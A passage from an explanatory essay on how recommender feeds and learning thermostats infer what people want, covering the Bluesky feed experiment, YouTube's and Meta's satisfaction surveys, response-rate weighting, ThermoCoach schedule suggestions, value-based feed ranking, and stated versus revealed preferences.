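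A field experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, measured enjoyment more directly. William Brady led the study, which *Nature* published and Northwestern University describes in *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The researchers recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed the latest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted posts from people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

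Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts.

The diversified feed consistently showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. After the election, people using the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. In this experiment, showing fewer toxic posts did not make the service less pleasant and may have improved it.

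The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so it is not clear that it achieved even its intended purpose. Other companies might still lose money by switching away from such a feed. Bluesky's users lean left, eight weeks is a short time, and users' enjoyment does not itself bring in revenue. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, people with a chronological feed spent less time on the apps.

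Some improvements would almost certainly reduce revenue. If Allcott and colleagues are right that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, a company that fully solved them would lose almost a third of its viewing time. Some people might like the app better and remain customers for longer, but that would have to offset a large loss of advertising revenue.

Meta's settlement also suggests that the company expects protections to be costly if it adopts them alone. Fortune (2026) reports that about 30 percent of the money, $5.3 billion by Meta's count, is due only if TikTok and YouTube each pay a matching share and accept a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks. Meta would then also tighten its own limits. On the day of the settlement, it published an open letter urging the two companies to join.

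Platformer calls limiting teenagers' use a prisoner's dilemma. If only Meta limits teenagers to an hour a day, they can spend the rest of the evening on TikTok, so Meta loses viewing time and the teenagers gain little. If every company sets a limit, the teenagers gain more and no company loses users to a less scrupulous rival. Meta may also like to see its competitors pay billions of dollars. Still, the dilemma shows a limit of imagining one caring company, which might lose its users to companies that cared less.

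### Whether the problem would outlast the incentive

Many critics consider the business model the root of the problem. King told Bansal and Hendrix that Facebook and Instagram were "optimized for maximum engagement and profitability" and not designed with anyone's health or safety in mind. On this view, companies would quickly learn what people want if their income depended on it. They already employ researchers, run surveys and test thousands of changes. Amazon, for example, found out that people were joining Prime by accident, and it didn't need a better theory of preference to do so.

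The opposing view is that even companies with perfect motives would have to guess what users want. When a family has a guest, the thermostat records the same data whatever the company's motives, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe a well-meaning platform that still makes its feed too hard to put down. Brady's experiment adds some empirical support. His team had no advertisers to satisfy, but the feed it built to maximise predicted engagement still amplified outrage.

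Brady's team chose engagement as the feed's target to imitate commercial platforms. The experiment shows that this target is enough to produce the outrage, even when whoever runs the feed has no profit motive. It can't show that anyone without that motive would have chosen the target and kept it for years.

Replacing the target doesn't automatically help users either. For several years, large platforms in the European Union have had to offer feeds that don't rely on personal profiles. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that Meta's optional chronological feed there has not led to measurable improvements in young people's satisfaction or well-being. This is weak evidence about the feed itself if few people switch to it. But a chronological feed doesn't infer what users want, so there was never much reason to expect it to solve a problem of inference.

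Commercial incentives seem to explain how long errors last better than how they begin. Even if Facebook had cared only about its users, it might well have given too much weight to reactions in January 2018, since its survey and experiments seemed to support that. It would have had less excuse for still doing so in 2020. Changing the incentives would fix nearly all of the problem with Prime but would do little for Nest's guest problem, because Nest already had good reason to keep its owners comfortable.

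Even a company with better incentives would need a way to tell whether its users were better off. The auditor of Meta's settlement will face this problem soon. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants the audit to measure whether the required changes work in practice, not only whether Meta has made them. Béjar wants someone other than Meta to measure the harm that young people experience. Viewing time can show whether Meta enforces its limits, but not whether teenagers are glad to have them.

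## Remedies that ask people instead of watching them

A company that wants to know whether people are glad they watched a video can ask them. But people open a video app to watch videos, and turn a thermostat's dial to get warm, so every question is an interruption. As with a shopping agent's requests for approval, asking is worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevents would be worse than the interruption. Some remedies need an occasional tap from a few users, while others require people to describe what they want and keep the description up to date.

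### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

YouTube says it learned in 2011 that a click doesn't mean someone watched a video. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos that turn out to show people talking about it. YouTube added viewing time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts viewing time as "valued" only if the viewer gives four or five. In a more recent explanation quoted by Search Engine Journal, the company still includes survey answers among the signs of satisfaction it uses.

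Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets and uses it to predict what everyone else would have answered. Suppose people watch a prank video for an average of 10 minutes, but only 30 percent would give it four stars or more. They watch a cooking lesson for an average of six minutes, and 80 percent would rate it that highly. If satisfied viewers watch for as long as the others, the lesson has more valued time per viewer, at 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 minutes against 10 × 0.3 = 3 for the prank.

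YouTube checks the model by holding back some survey answers from training and comparing them with the model's predictions. This shows how well the model predicts the answers of people who respond to surveys, who may not be typical users.

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, studied this problem in 2020 using data from a large commercial recommender system. Users answered only about 2 percent of its surveys, and the response rate was higher where satisfaction was higher. An invented example shows the effect:

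| | Surveys shown | Users who are satisfied | Users who answer | Answers | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 5,000 | 80% | 3% | 150 | 120 |
| Occasional users | 5,000 | 40% | 1% | 50 | 20 |

Sixty percent of these users are satisfied, but 140 of the 200 answers, or 70 percent, are favourable. The researchers' solution was to train their model to predict each person's chance of answering as well, and to weight the answers accordingly:

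weight = 1 / chance of answering

An answer from a daily user then stands for about 33 people, and one from an occasional user stands for 100. The weighted total is 4,000 + 2,000 = 6,000 satisfied users out of 10,000, which is correct.

In a live test, this method reduced unsatisfying experiences overall. They fell most among people who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most often. However, weighting corrects only for differences the company can observe. If two occasional users have identical records and only the happier one answers, the company will assume the other is equally happy.

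Facebook has adopted a similar approach for Reels, its short videos. It asks randomly selected users, "How well does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a five-point scale (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). According to Lakhani's *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement* (2026), Meta's earlier signals identified what users wanted to see with a precision of 48.3 percent, so more than half of the videos they picked out were not ones users wanted. The survey model raised the precision to 63.2 percent. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that engagement, retention and satisfaction also rose, though all these results are the company's own.

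*USM* (2024) reports smaller gains from a survey model meant to limit bad experiences. In A/B tests, the rates at which surveyed users reported sexual or inappropriate content fell by 1.44 to 3.9 percent.

The wording of the question matters. Someone who loves true-crime videos but is trying to stop watching them at midnight could truthfully give the top answer to Meta's question. Ratings of single videos can also fail to show that a session went on too long, because a person who meant to watch five videos and watched nine might give all nine four stars.

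Viewers can also be satisfied with misinformation. Arab News reported that YouTube began promoting videos by predicted satisfaction despite concerns that this could trap people in bubbles of misinformation. YouTube accepts that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it also trains its system on human evaluators' judgments of quality, which can override the survey predictions. When it used this override to demote sensational tabloid videos, viewing time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. Ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted had a related limit, since it left hostility towards the other political side about the same.

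### Telling a thermostat what to forget

Yang and Newman proposed exception flagging for the thermostat that learned a guest's preferred temperature. The thermostat would learn from the dial by default, but people could flag adjustments it shouldn't learn from.

In the earlier example of a simple learner, three evenings at 72°F lowered the family's setting from 76°F to 73.37°F. If the family flagged all three evenings, the setting would stay at 76°F. If they started flagging on the second evening, the setting would drop to 74.8°F and stay there. A thermostat that kept its records could let them flag the first evening later and then recalculate the setting.

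Yang and Newman preferred this to asking for more feedback in general. A learning thermostat makes most of its changes when nobody is looking, so people have few chances to correct them. The researchers also doubted that people would put up with a special training period, or regularly inspect a schedule, for something as unimportant as a thermostat.

Yang and Newman thought a flag for marking an adjustment as an exception would be easy to build, but they weren't sure that people would always know at the time that it was one. For example, a daughter who comes for the weekend may end up staying until her baby is born. It might be easier to tell afterwards, but then the thermostat would have to prompt people to review old adjustments, and they didn't know when or how it should do so. They left the idea for others to test.

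People also need to know that the thermostat is about to learn something. Yang and Newman suggest explaining the software in small pieces during ordinary use. For example, the dial could show a message that the house will now cool to 72°F every evening, which would give a family with a guest a reason to press the flag.

### Offering a choice of schedules

A thermostat can also propose a schedule and wait for an answer. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues) describes a trial of ThermoCoach, an experimental system that emailed suggestions to households. In the summer of 2014, researchers installed Nest thermostats and occupancy sensors in homes within 30 miles of each other and compared three groups over 12 weeks. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, another used Nest's Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, and the third programmed it by hand but received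 ThermoCoach's suggestions in August. All three groups got Nest's monthly energy report.

ThermoCoach used six weeks of sensor data to estimate when each home was likely to be empty. It proposed letting the house get warmer during those hours and keeping the household's usual temperature for the rest of the day. It emailed people their current schedule beside three alternatives, with predicted savings of 5, 7 and 10 percent and an estimate of how much comfort they would lose with each. People could activate a schedule with one click or edit it first.

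The homes that received suggestions saved 4.7 percent more energy than those with manual schedules, and 12.4 percent more than those with Nest's automation. Eight of the 13 adopted a new schedule, including all six that had kept the same temperature all day. None of the nine homes in the other two groups that had kept one temperature changed. The energy figures are rough because there were so few homes, but this contrast suggests that the emails made a difference. The participants were unusually well educated, with a master's degree or doctorate in 25 of the 36 households interviewed.

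A schedule can save energy without suiting anyone. The refusals are better evidence of what people wanted, because they often depended on facts that ThermoCoach did not take into account. Laura (the researchers changed the names) kept rabbits and thought the suggested daytime temperature of 87°F was far too high for them. Emma's family rejected a warmer setting at night because she was already having hot flashes. An automatic system using the same data would have warmed both houses.

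People didn't catch every mistake when they approved a schedule. Two families noticed a problem only after accepting one, in one case because their fish looked unwell. Another participant, Liz, accepted a schedule without realising it included a setting of 83°F. Whenever she saw that number on the thermostat she turned it down, but it didn't occur to her to check the schedule. Her adjustments were better evidence of what she wanted than her approval had been, and she later said that ThermoCoach should have emailed her again once she kept overriding the schedule.

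### Feeds that follow stated values

Ranking a feed by what people say they value takes more work from them. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the same 19 basic values as the study that compared X's feed with its users' values. GPT-4o scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Each value also had a weight between −1 and 1, and the ranking score combined the two:

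score = Σ (weight of value × strength of value in the post)

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about a kind neighbour that scores 4 for caring and 0 for achievement gets 4 points. A charity founder's post about winning an award scores 5 for caring and 6 for achievement, so it gets 5 − 3 = 2 points.

In the first experiment, 141 X users saw two versions of their own feed side by side. One was in X's order, and the other gave priority to a value they had ranked highly in a questionnaire. They identified the reordered feed in 76.1 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

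In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised the resulting feed 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for those who changed several. Some participants who could move all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed, while some who could move only a few complained that they had to leave out values that mattered to them.

Participants who had all 19 sliders created feeds whose order barely correlated with X's (average rank correlation 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That goes further than their evidence, because they tested whether people could recognise a feed, not whether they preferred it, and someone may recognise a feed full of caring posts but still find it dull.

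In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together a news feed for an invented person. The participants considered their own feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one that maximised engagement. But they were choosing for somebody else, which may be easier than resisting a tempting headline themselves. The researchers also deliberately left out four people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences.

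### Asking while people scroll

People can also forget that a settings page exists. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that asks for preferences inside YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write in plain language what they want to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts". If the extension can't determine whether a video fits a request, it asks the user. It also suggests new preferences, for example when someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one.

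Compass carries out these requests by turning them into viewing behaviour, which YouTube's algorithm already learns from. When fewer than 6 percent of the videos over 48 hours match a "see more" request, Compass searches for suitable ones, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If the recommendations are slow to change, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed. It also removes videos the user wants to avoid.

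Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over 10 days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full version. The other seven could state the same kinds of preference, but had to open a separate page to do so and later press a button to update the feed.

| Result | Full version | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that matched a "see more" request | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
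| Refinements to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

The 0.14 comes from a single refinement by one of the seven people. Another forgot about the extension and called it "out of sight, out of mind".

The first two rows are partly a result of how Compass works, since it inserted 107 videos and ran its background viewing much more often in the full version. There was no significant difference in how many unwanted videos people saw or in whether they felt their time was well spent, but people using the full version did feel more in control of their feed. The researchers recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth, and 10 days is too short to learn whether people would tire of the questions.

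Large platforms mostly offer simpler controls. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes a "Not Interested" button that Facebook added in an October update to its video recommendations, and says it should help the algorithm learn faster "in theory". Outside researchers have found mixed results when testing equivalent buttons on YouTube and TikTok. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, YouTube users who already knew about the button rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

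### Inferring motives from screenshots

If people won't keep a list of preferences up to date, software could try to infer their reasons by watching them more closely. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with several days of screenshots from someone's computer. Language models describe what the person did, group actions that seem to share a motive or to conflict, and write an explanation for each group. They then repeat the process to combine explanations from different days into broader ones.

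For example, a person might switch between three note-taking apps, spend an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandon a half-written outline. Each action means little alone, but together they suggest that the person enjoys setting up productivity tools more than using them.

Nine participants rated such explanations of their own behaviour, along with statements from an existing method that were more factual. On a scale from −3 to 3, the explanations averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the participants, compared with −0.37 for the factual statements. The explanations scored slightly lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. That difference was not statistically significant, but a study of nine people could easily miss a real loss of accuracy.

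In a second test, 12 people rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. For meeting their underlying needs, they gave proposals based on the explanations an average of 4.60 out of 7, compared with 3.84 for proposals based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

The explanations are still guesses from behaviour. Zhao and colleagues point out that juggling administrative tasks may look like overcommitment when combined with some observations and like procrastination when combined with others. A language model can choose between these explanations because it has learned many human assumptions about why people do things. This probably makes its guesses better than a thermostat's, but some of the assumptions will be wrong for a particular person.

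One explanation treated the time a participant spent cooking with friends as a threat to his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but disagreed that this was bad, and said the explanation had made him wonder, "do I have a problem?" Another participant found several explanations misleading because the software had observed her only during spring break and, like the thermostat with the guest, had treated an unusual week as a normal one.

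People's own ratings are a weak check on explanations like these, because a well-written description of someone's character can seem true of almost anybody. One participant said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. The evidence would be more convincing if people could tell explanations of their own behaviour from explanations of another participant's. Until then, an agent would be safer if it let people see and reject its explanation before acting on it.

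### When people's answers don't match what they do

People often choose things outside their stated interests. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed records from January to June 2026 for a mobile news app that asks users to select the categories that interest them. Among 698 users, 77 percent had selected the category they went on to read most.

Much of this apparent match is chance. When Park shuffled the selections so that each user was compared with someone else's interests, the figure was still 62 percent, presumably because many people select and read the same popular categories.

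Park also compared each user's whole selection with the three categories they clicked on most:

overlap = number of categories in both sets / number of categories in either set

If someone selects politics, business, sport and science but mostly reads politics, health and celebrity news, one of the six categories is in both sets, so the overlap is 1/6, or 0.17. The average overlap in the app was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled selections.

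Overlap can be low even when people describe their interests accurately. A user who selects six interests and reads about only three of them gets 0.5, even though every article fits the selection. Many users had also clicked on very few articles, and the average rose to 0.31 among those with at least ten clicks. Headline sections accounted for 65 percent of clicks, so people may have been following the day's news rather than their usual interests. An app that learned only from clicks could therefore mistake a week of election coverage for a lasting interest in politics, though the selections alone would miss much of what people chose to read.

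Asking people to list their interests in advance also assumes they already know what those interests are. In the Compass study, people mostly wrote preferences in response to a video they had just seen or something happening in their lives, such as football's Champions League. This is a good reason to ask repeatedly, but doing so makes more work for users. One ThermoCoach participant said she could rarely find half an hour to set a new schedule.

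What people say they want can depend on a false belief, just as what they do can, such as turning up the heat to warm a room faster. Jim, another ThermoCoach participant, kept his house at about 76°F all day because he had grown up hearing that a constant setting was the most efficient. He would probably have given that schedule if a survey had asked for his preference. When ThermoCoach showed him an alternative with a predicted saving, he tried it and later said he was willing to experiment further. Steven held the same belief but was less persuaded. He accepted the schedule with the largest predicted saving, then edited it so that the temperature hardly changed.
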